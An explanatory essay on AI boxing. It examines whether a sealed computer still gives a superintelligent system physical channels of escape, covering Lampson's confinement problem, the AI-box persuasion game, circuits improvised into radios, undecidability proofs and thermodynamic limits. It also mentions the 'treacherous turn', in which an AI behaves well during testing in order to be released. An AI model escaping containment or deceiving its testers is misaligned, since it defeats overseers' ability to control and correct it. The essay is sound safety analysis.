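# Why AI boxing proposals underestimate the physical resources available to a boxed superintelligent system

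## What AI boxing is and what it assumes

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, means running a possibly dangerous artificial intelligence so that it can sense and affect the outside world only through channels its operators chose. It appeals to people because it seems to postpone the hard problem of giving a very capable AI goals that people would approve of, for which methods are still imperfect. A system with bad goals but no means of acting on them ought to do no harm, and its operators could test or question it in the meantime. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an article on the Alignment Forum's wiki, describe boxing as a common proposal and doubt that it would work in the long term.

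Most of the debate concerns a superintelligent system, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s and thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Boxing is meant for a machine that people can't count on to be docile.

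### A computer in a locked room

An AI box could be a computer in a locked room, with a keyboard, a text-only screen, and one operator. The AI runs only on this computer, which has no cable or wireless link to any other. Security engineers call this an air gap. *Isolation*, a lecture from Stanford's computer security course, puts the air gap at the hardware end of a range of techniques for running untrusted code. It lists AI agents among the kinds of code that need such treatment, alongside browser extensions and old mail programs.

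The designers of this room intend the screen and the keyboard to be the only ways through the wall. They would call the box sealed if they believed they had closed every other way, but they could be wrong.

The substrate is the physical machine the AI runs on, together with its power supply, its cooling and everything else in the room. In this report, a physical resource is any matter, energy or physical effect in the substrate that the AI's computation could influence.

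A channel is any path by which one side of the wall can affect the other. Outward channels, such as the screen, carry information out of the box, and they matter only if there is a receiver, something outside that responds to what arrives. Inward channels, such as the keyboard, bring in facts about the outside. If the AI learned from human writing before it was boxed, that writing was also an inward channel, and it carried a great deal of information.

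Some channels exist that nobody chose. The computer's fans run faster when its processors work harder, so a person in the corridor can hear that the machine is busy. The noise is a side channel, a physical effect of a computation that unintentionally reveals something about it. The same noise would become a covert channel if the program deliberately used it to pass information to that person.

The wiki entry *boxed ai* defines a boxed AI as one with "extremely restricted manipulable channels of causal interaction" with the outside universe. Because this definition covers causal interaction of any kind, cutting the network connection is only one step towards a box. The designers still have to account for every other way the machine affects its surroundings.

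### Where the idea came from

The problem also arises with ordinary programs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. It might do its job perfectly and also pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that such a leak is hard to notice because, unlike a wrong answer, it generally leaves the customer no evidence.

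Lampson wrote that total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would be enough to stop leaks. He dismissed it as impractical because even routine operating system services can carry information. The remaining option was to find and block the paths by which information could leak. He sorted these into storage that another program can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". His example of a covert channel was a program's effect on system load. Shmatikov's university slides on Lampson's note, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add power consumption as another example.

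Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He said that one must list them all and block each, yet he doubted that any rigorous way of finding them all would exist for a system of even moderate complexity. His own list consisted of the six examples he could think of. He also mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: capping how much information the covert channels can carry.

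Lampson's setting was easier to secure than an AI box in at least two ways. First, a human programmer had to think of the leak beforehand and write it into the program, whereas a superintelligent system could look for one itself while running. Second, Lampson's customer only had to worry about losing secrets, but the operator of an AI box has to worry about any outside effect the system could steer, even one that reveals no secret.

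Later work considered confining superhuman minds rather than leaky programs. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by restricting them with rules or physical confinement and inspecting their results. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would last about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

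Vinge presented this as an argument about physical confinement, but his captive does not break out of the house. The captive sends advice over the data link that the masters installed, and the masters open the door. Vinge also assumed only what he called weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs faster. He suspected that a better kind of mind would differ from ours far more deeply, and remarked that a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level might not add up to any human insight.

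In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the strictest form of AI boxing, which he called the leakproof singularity. Developers would create their AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, watch how it behaved, and only then decide whether to give it access to our world. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible or at least pointless, because observing the simulation already lets information out. He added that the designers must also stop information from leaking in, a requirement earlier writers had mostly overlooked. A system that has read human texts can model its observers' psychology even if it never talks to them, and a system that has read nothing might still draw conclusions from quirks in the design of its world. He still favoured simulated worlds for early systems because he thought they were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a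 body. Designers would choose the laws of the simulated world, but the simulation would still have to run on a real computer.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied a more modest arrangement, the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable challenges even in this narrow case. The computer in the locked room is an oracle if the operator types only questions and the screen shows only answers. The definition of an oracle describes a result, which the room's designers have to achieve with equipment.

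By 2016, computer scientists were treating AI boxing as a problem similar to Lampson's. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to build a container for testing AI systems whose abilities and motives are unknown. Their first requirement was to prevent unintended input and output channels, and they did not consider an air gap sufficient.

### The AI-box experiment

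The best-known evidence about boxing comes from a game that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a short dialogue published in 2002. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other answers that the security of the box does not matter because "Humans are not secure", and a mind that thinks faster and better than a person could use a text-only terminal to persuade someone to let it out. The first speaker cannot imagine any words that would persuade him, so they agree to test the idea with a human playing the AI.

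Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July. He staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, which the other player would collect by keeping him in. Both games had a minimum length of two hours and a rule of secrecy, and little else. Afterwards he wrote a fuller protocol:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness.
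- The AI player may lie, and may threaten or promise anything within the fiction. He may offer the real person on the other side nothing.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count.
- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both consent.

Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for larger sums, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Bloom and Multicore also record 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached his subjects himself and set no time limit. He won many but not all of them. Other people have since repeated the game, and one described losing it in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*.

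Yudkowsky has never published transcripts of his games. He argued that anyone who read one would still believe they would not have been persuaded themselves. He may well be right, but without transcripts, outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would have worked on someone with more than ten dollars at stake. His two losses came in games with larger stakes, which gives some support to that doubt. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right. They refute the claim that text could never persuade someone who has firmly resolved to say no, but they don't establish a success rate against trained staff, and a human player can't show what a superintelligent system could do.

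*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and had been paid to research the issues. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did. In another experiment, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for a charity.

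None of these participants was guarding anything, and shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is far from persuading them to release an AI they have sworn to contain. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information the AI could produce, which the operator of a text screen can limit.

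Other remedies target the same channel. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers, where the AI would have to convince all or most of them. Babcock and colleagues recommended that developers not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. A strict enough designer could remove both the screen and the operator, though this would clearly make the system less useful.

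### What the game takes for granted

The game could not have tested hardware, because the "AI" was a man typing in a chat channel and the box was imaginary. The protocol also deliberately excludes other escape routes. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or grants a restricted internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI player has still not won. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but he set that possibility aside too. Even if gatekeepers had won every game, the designers of the locked room would not have learned whether it was sealed.

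Both speakers in the 2002 dialogue assume, for the sake of argument, that the single channel is the machine's only way out, and they disagree about whether the operator will give way. The wiki entry *strong uncontainability* separates the psychological and physical issues more carefully. The question there is whether designers could restrict an oracle so that human psychology, with all its unknown weak points, is out of reach, and so that its remaining causal contact with the universe offers a set of options "too small and flat to contain interesting options". The entry leaves open whether anyone could rule out a boxed AI reaching unknown physical domains, and whether the most confidence one could reasonably have in such a box is nearer 20% or 80%.

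The persuasion argument concerns the first of those conditions. Suppose the designers have met it, so the screen is dark, the operator has gone home, and the computer is still running in the locked room. It has no network connection, no robot arm, and no sensors such as a camera or a microphone. The computer itself is a physical object in the room and belongs in any count of the AI's tools. Most people would leave it out and conclude that the AI has no tools, because they would count only the devices that somebody attached to the computer for a purpose.

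## The argument, premise by premise

Anyone who counts only the attached devices leaves out the processors, the power supply, the fans, the metal case and the air that they warm. The argument that a sealed computer still has tools starts from these things. Its defenders have mostly made it piecemeal, in short essays and wiki entries, so it helps to write out the steps:

1. A running AI is a physical system with far more states than its designers describe.
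2. Its computation influences some of those states.
3. Nobody can list every effect that might matter.
4. A superintelligent system could use what it knows to find effects that are missing from the designers' list.
5. Some of those effects reach a receiver outside the box.

The designers of the locked room might call it safe because they have closed every channel they know of, by leaving out the network cable, switching off the screen and muffling the fans. The conclusion is that any such safety case is fragile if the five premises hold, because it depends on a list of channels that nobody can show to be complete.

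In a safety case by bound, the designers rely instead on a physical limit, such as the energy available in the room or the strength of its shielding. The limit caps every channel, including those nobody has thought of. The five premises alone do not weaken such a case.

The first two premises are also true of a pocket calculator. People don't worry about calculators because calculators don't search for effects they could use. Premise 4 adds that search. Premise 5 is needed because an effect may have no receiver, as is usually the case with the heat that every running computer gives off.

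These premises do not prove that a superintelligent system is certain to escape. The designers may have written a complete list without being able to prove it complete, in which case the room is sealed. Proving that escape is certain would require showing that every possible box leaves some usable effect open, that the system finds it, and that something outside responds in a way that helps the system. Premise 5 is about boxed computers in general, and a particular room could be an exception.

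*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a warning about claims of impossibility, which Yudkowsky wrote to defend the project of building a friendly AI against people who dismissed it out of hand. To say that something cannot be done, he wrote, is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample refutes it. "This room has no open channel" and "no room could hold a superintelligent system" are both claims of this type. Yudkowsky also noted that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". A designer who inspects a locked room and calls escape impossible usually has grounds only for the second meaning.

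Yampolskiy argues for the first kind of impossibility, that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. He adds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. Even if he is right about control in general, a particular machine might not escape a particular room.

### Rich domains

Premise 3 draws on what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain. A domain is whatever an agent acts in, such as a board game or the internet. It is rich, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions. First, it has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for us to find all the best ones. Second, what we know about how the domain works gives us no easy way to absolutely rule out that some event will happen or that an agent could reach some goal.

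His examples run from logical tic-tac-toe, through chess and Go as purely logical games, to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and finally the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go, even though a child can learn never to lose the logical version, because its domain also includes the two people playing and the table they play at.

The second condition allows a safety case based on a bound, since a domain with endless strategies is still not rich if known laws rule out the feared outcome. The wiki entry *strong uncontainability* gives an example from chemistry. We know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to believe, without trying every mixture, that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

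The qualification about reagents is important because people have since turned base metals into gold, although the gold is radioactive, as the web developer Maciej Cegłowski points out in *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk published on his site Idle Words. A chemist in 1850 who said that nobody could ever make gold from lead by any means would have been wrong, and could not have named the means he had overlooked. So a bound protects a box only under the conditions for which someone has established it.

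Yudkowsky claims more broadly that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world are entangled with so many others. His example is a chess game between real players. To win, a player could choose a move likely to fool or annoy this particular opponent, or try to make him forget something. The player could also bribe him with candy or a promise to lose later games, drug him, shoot him, or switch the pieces while he isn't looking. The player could pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The player could even force some poorly designed circuits to act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent that rearranges the universe to look as if the player had won. There might also be an entirely different way to achieve whatever winning was meant to accomplish.

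The computer in the locked room can't use most of these options, because it has no hands, no candy and, once the operator has gone home, no opponent. Only the radio needs nothing beyond the machine itself. Yudkowsky was referring to a real case, in which an evolutionary search built a radio out of transistors meant for something else. The chess example is good evidence that the world at large is rich, but much weaker evidence that a sealed room is, because the designers have deliberately removed most of what makes the world rich.

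Yudkowsky also gave a numerical version of this premise, since "almost all" and "might be" are vague. His threshold is a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, a machine that can only report whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. If a superintelligent system's options are any more complicated than that, he thinks we should assign at least a 1/3 probability to its being cognitively uncontainable, meaning roughly that we can't think of everything it might do.

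This threshold is very low, and nearly any system worth building would exceed it. Yudkowsky stipulates the number to make the claim definite and does not derive it from anything. The claim still allows up to a 2/3 chance that we could anticipate the system's options. The number is also not a probability of escape, since a system might have options we never imagined, none of which would let it escape.

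His practical advice is easier to accept than his number. Designers should be slow to call a domain narrow, and should flag every point where safety depends on that assumption, because an agent smarter than us might exploit the smallest gap in our reasoning about why we are safe.

### Weak and strong uncontainability

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when the human mind can't hold all its possible strategies or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in chess for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board. Its physical behavior is still containable for him, because he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

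The usual reason for this is that the agent is smarter than we are. If you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. But Yudkowsky notes that an agent less capable than a human could also surprise us if it searched a part of the space that people find hard to handle. Designers therefore have less reason to feel safe boxing only systems of modest ability. Such a system could find an effect missing from the list by searching differently, without any deep understanding of physics.

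Some domains are so small that intelligence doesn't help. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only as long as the agent can't turn some transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. If it could, it had real-world options all along, and we had described its situation wrongly. He writes that "every game and every computer is embedded into the extremely complicated real world". That is close to premises 1 and 2, but it doesn't establish how much of the world a given computer can influence.

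Strong uncontainability is a worse condition, in which the agent also knows facts that we don't. Suppose you asked someone in the 11th century how to cool a house. He might suggest running cool river water over some surfaces. If you then showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it worked, he would not recognise it as a solution. *Strong uncontainability* points out that he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor. Even if he drew the exact blueprint by chance, he would not expect it to cool anything.

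If a safety case relies on a list of physical effects, weak uncontainability means that the dangerous effect is missing from the list, though a larger team or a longer search might add it. Under strong uncontainability, the effect could already be on the list, with a mistaken explanation of why it is harmless. More people with the same knowledge would probably approve the same explanation.

The comparison with air conditioners has a limit. The 11th-century householder could have kept one out without understanding it, by letting no strange objects into the house. The designers of a box can exclude most equipment in the same way, but they can't exclude the computer, because the AI needs it to run.

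*Strong uncontainability* gives two kinds of argument for the strong condition. One points to domains that are complicated and partly unknown. The other generalises from history. The 10th century could not have contained the 20th, although the same species lived in both, so we have little reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. On the other side, we appear to know some domains very well, as in the case of lead and gold. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, gives a little further evidence. If physics allowed travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, which is a reason to doubt that an AI could discover a way to do it. But this evidence applies only to the most extreme abilities, and an AI would not need to travel faster than light to affect something in the corridor.

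The historical argument also leaves out how people learned what they know, which took a thousand years and laboratories. The computer in the locked room has no laboratory, which is a difficulty for premise 4. Cegłowski makes a similar point about intelligence in general. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he argues, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that a single rack of servers could hold several villages of Einsteins, who would share each new insight at once and start from all of humanity's accumulated knowledge.

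This answer is fair if the stranded designers' problem was having too few minds, but it is weaker for a system that lacks equipment. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for effects that follow from physics the system already knows or can test on its own hardware, and least plausible for effects that depend on physics nobody has discovered.

### The chimpanzee and the helicopter

*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what he thought was some evidence on whether we are in the position of the 11th-century householder. It begins with an imagined argument over whether a superintelligence could do things that look like magic, such as crossing an air gap. Skeptics say that some of these feats may be physically impossible. The other side replies that everything looks impossible to a mind too limited to see how it could be done. For example,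 a chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

The sober thinkers can answer that the step from chimpanzee to human may have happened only once. People can't build starships, but they can imagine them, so a starship built by a greater mind would not completely surprise them. Alexander suggests on their behalf that perhaps no inventions remain that would surprise us as a helicopter would surprise a chimpanzee, only ones we can already imagine and that somebody may or may not build.

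Imagining that a superintelligent system might send out "some kind of radiation" is a bit like imagining a starship, in that it describes the result and leaves out the engineering. That isn't enough for a safety case that has to list every specific channel, but it may be enough for one that relies on a bound, such as a shield that weakens all radiation of that kind, however the machine produces it.

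Alexander's evidence came from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, identified the exact beach in a picture that showed little more than sand, surf and a kite. To rule out cheating, Alexander used one Street View image and several old photographs of his own that were not online, removed metadata that might reveal the location, and flipped each picture left to right.

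The first picture showed a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico. o3 named the right region but missed the spot by about 110 miles. The second showed rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, planted on a mountain in Nepal, and o3 located it to within a few kilometres. It could not place a college dorm room, though it correctly dated the photo to between 2000 and 2007. It guessed that a close-up of a Michigan lawn came from the Pacific Northwest. It identified a plain brown rectangle, cropped from a picture of the Mekong, as the Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth guess. When Alexander ran the test again and added that the picture dated from 2008, the Mekong became its first choice. It guessed Minnesota for a photo of his old house in Michigan, although that photo contained far more detail than the one of the plain.

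Alexander found the results uncanny but, on reflection, slightly reassuring, because the model seemed to use cues that people can understand, such as vegetation, sky colour and types of rock, and it could not place pictures that contained too little information. He then doubted this reassurance, since every feat might look like simple pattern-matching once you are used to it.

I would be wrong to

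 relax, a cautious designer might think, merely because I can follow the trick once I have seen it. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, the test is evidence of weak uncontainability at most. People had not expected so much to be readable in a picture of rocks, but they understood the explanation when they heard it.

Even the weak reading is open to doubt. Sam Patterson, an expert GeoGuessr player, lost to o3 only narrowly, and a few other people beat its score on the same images. Alexander, however, thought those images were too easy to separate the best players. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, he collected mixed results from readers who ran their own tests. One reader tried five photos and got one exact answer, one correct country, two guesses in the wrong part of the Mediterranean and one on the wrong continent. Goedecke later found, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did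 not work*, that the elaborate instructions Piper and Alexander had used made no useful difference, and that newer models lacked o3's skill.

The test also concerns what a system can infer from a picture, which is different from what it can do to a room. It still supports a modest form of premise 4, that a system can find more in a familiar signal than people expect. MIRI gives a clearer example, in which software with a webcam measures your heart rate from slight colour changes in your face. A person looking at you probably can't do that.

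### Whether anything could refute premise 3

Cegłowski distrusts this style of argument. He calls AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", and compares its believers to people in robes who come to your door with an airtight case that a UFO is on its way. Even if you can't fault their reasoning, he says, you should suspect a cult. In his talk, an AI on a server can't act directly and has to get its way by talking to people. MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough, since an AI could use one to send email, hire staff or rent more computers. Both sides considered only attached devices, so neither addressed sealed hardware.

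The complaint, applied to premise 3, is that not knowing what a machine could do is no evidence that it could do anything in particular. A further part of the complaint is that no observation seems able to refute the premise, because its defender can always say that the dangerous effect is one nobody has thought of yet.

The legal scholar John Danaher makes a similar complaint in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He starts from the problem of evil. Some suffering seems to serve no greater good, which looks like evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that we can't judge, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Danaher sees the same reasoning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during testing because it knows that this will get it released. If good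 behaviour is never evidence of good intentions, no amount of testing can reassure us.

Danaher thinks this might reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity, because we would have to suspect every existing AI of hiding its abilities. But he also thinks Bostrom might be right, in which case we should be far more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. He objects that the debate uses an "absurdly low modal standard", under which a scenario need only be possible to carry great practical weight. His criticism concerns claims about an AI's motives, but someone who says "there may be another" every time a channel is closed is using the same standard.

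Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company, give a more recent version in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they attack Yudkowsky's claims about the goals AI systems will have. They say that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. They ask that a theory about future systems make predictions people can test on earlier ones, not that anyone demonstrate it with a superintelligence.

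Defenders of premise 3 can meet that demand better than they could in the dispute about motives. If designers' lists tend to be incomplete, security researchers should keep finding new channels in machines that others thought closed, and automated searches should sometimes use physical effects that their designers left out. Researchers can check both predictions on ordinary hardware. Cegłowski's own talk offers some support, since he complains that we can't even build a secure webcam and that heavily audited code can hide crippling errors for years.

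Defenders can also point out that a designer who presents a safety case based on a list is making the sweeping claim that no dangerous channel remains. Someone who doubts this only has to argue that the designer hasn't shown it, not that a dangerous channel exists. The colleague with the cookies is a poor comparison because nobody has asked the office to certify that poisoning is impossible.

Critics still have good replies. The discovery of new channels shows that earlier lists were incomplete, but not that the missing channels would have been useful to a machine in an empty room. And if the possibility of an unknown effect is enough to reject this box, it is enough to reject every other safety measure, including switching the computer off. A defender of the argument who won't say what evidence would satisfy him is in the position Danaher describes.

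He would most naturally ask for a bound, and Cegłowski opens his talk with an example of one. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei in a self-sustaining reaction. They analysed it, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. People dispute whether anyone can establish such a bound for a box, notably for the sealed room that the AI researcher Michael Cohen proposed.

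The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to the claim that something always remains open, whatever the designers do, but not to the more modest claim that nobody has a method for showing a list to be complete. Anyone could refute the modest claim by producing such a method, though Lampson doubted that one would exist.

### The proof that containment is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. People sometimes cite this result as if it settled the debate over boxing. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for memory) and every input, whether the machine will eventually stop.

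Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always correctly determine whether program R, given input D, would harm people. Take any Turing machine T and input I, and write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that runs T on I and, if T halts, does something harmful. This program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so running Harm on it would determine whether T halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

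To apply the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that it has at least one harmful action available. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that in practice you would not know whether the checking program was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain it.

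In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk object that the result covers arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. The researchers trace the core of the argument to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and add that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

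Alfonseca and colleagues mention busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them, but particular cases can be solved. Even the case of machines with five internal states was open in 2021. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, runs longer than any other five-state machine that stops.

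The proof also counts a system as "containable" only if a control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A room that let nothing out would fail this test, even if it kept everyone safe, because it would also block harmless actions. The paper mentions complete isolation, for instance inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields. Its objection is that people would lose the benefits of the AI, and it offers no proof that the cage would leak.

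One step of the proof assumes that a running computation cannot affect the outside world. HaltHarm has to be harmless while it is running T, or it could cause harm even if T never halts. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". That is true of Turing's idealised machine, which has no power supply, but a real computer running T draws current and gives off heat from the first step, long before it reaches any harmful instruction. The theorem remains valid, but it assumes the isolation that premises 2 and 5 call into question.

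## How many physical states a computer has, and how many a program can steer

Programmers can usually ignore this current and heat and treat a real computer almost as if it were Turing's idealised machine, because hardware engineers have designed it so that most of its physics doesn't affect the answer. Premises 1 and 2 are about the physics that remains.

### The digital abstraction

A computer represents a 0 or a 1 as a voltage, and a voltage can take any value in a continuous range. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *The Digital Abstraction* begins with a system that uses the whole range. It encodes the brightness of each point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, then passes the picture through a chain of components that should leave it unchanged. Each component gets the voltage slightly wrong. Later components can't correct the error, because the wrong voltage would be right for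 a slightly different picture, so the errors add up and the picture comes out blurred.

Engineers avoid this by giving up nearly all the information a voltage could carry. Suppose every component must send a 0 as less than 0.1 volts, but must accept anything below 0.3 volts as a 0. Noise can then raise the voltage by up to 0.2 volts without changing the result, and the next component sends out a clean 0 again. This allowance is called a noise margin. A similar rule applies to 1s at the top of the range, and components may do anything with the voltages in between. Engineers treat timing similarly, specifying the longest time a component may take to settle and ignoring exactly when it settles within that time.

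Under the digital abstraction, one logical state of a chip can correspond to an enormous number of physical states. A wire carrying a 0 might be at 0.02 or 0.07 volts, and the chip might be cool or hot, but the program would give the same answer.

The lecture lists some sources of noise, including wire resistance, interference between neighbouring wires, small manufacturing differences, heat and outside fields, and then adds "The list goes on!" Engineers don't need a complete list, because they can predict how large the noise will be and set the margin to exceed it. Ordinary chip design relies on this bound, and it works extremely well for keeping the bits correct. But the margin doesn't stop the bits from affecting the machine's surroundings. Even when a voltage stays within its margin, it still varies, and so do the heat and fields that go with it.

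The abstraction also makes things harder for a boxed system, because each component removes the difference between 0.02 and 0.07 volts before it passes the bit on. A program can detect that difference only with a sensor, or if the difference has an effect large enough to change a bit or a delay.

### Counting the states in a gram of silicon

Physicists use entropy to count the states that such a description leaves out. The entropy of an object is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with what we can measure from outside, such as temperature and volume, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it into bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the exact arrangement. A hundred coins, each showing heads or tails, have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, so identifying one takes 100 bits.

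Chips are mostly silicon. CODATA, an international committee that agrees on scientific reference values, puts the entropy of crystalline silicon at 25°C at 18.81 joules per kelvin per mole. A mole of silicon weighs about 28.09 grams, so one gram has an entropy of 0.67 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, converts this to about 7 × 10²² bits, or a little over three bits per atom.

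By comparison, 80 gigabytes of memory, a common amount for an AI chip a few years ago, holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits. One gram of silicon therefore has about a hundred billion times as many bits of entropy as this memory has bits of data. For NVIDIA's Rubin, a current AI chip with 288 gigabytes, the ratio is still about 30 billion. Premise 1, that a running AI has far more physical states than its designers describe, is true by a wide margin.

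In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast an "ultimate laptop" could run and how much it could store if it used all of its matter to compute. The laptop has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy limits its speed, because a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move between two fully distinguishable states, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Setting E to mc², the kilogram's entire energy, gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The laptop's entropy limits its memory to roughly 2 × 10³¹ bits.

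To reach these limits, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10²⁵ bits and 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Both estimates assume complete control over the machine's exact state, which he expects to be hard to achieve.

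A boxed program has far less control over its hardware than Lloyd's limits assume. Conventional computers use what he calls "billions and billions of electrons" to register a single bit, because this makes the bit stable and controllable, and a program can't address those electrons individually. His cap of 10⁵⁰ operations per second is therefore little help to either side, since it is too high to support a safety case and critics of boxing can't treat it as computing power available to a boxed system. Lloyd later wrote in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all physical systems register and process information, so his sense of those terms must cover inert objects such as stones.

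### What a computation does to its surroundings

Physics supports premise 2, that the computation influences some of these states, because a computer can't erase information without disturbing the matter around it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) calculates this as about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Lloyd explains that the laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the information in an erased bit must move either into another bit or into the microscopic motion of molecules.

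Charles Bennett showed in 1973, however, that a computer could in principle perform any computation without erasing anything, by using only reversible steps. Current AI chips don't work this way, and Lloyd notes that even his ideal computer would have to give off heat to correct its errors.

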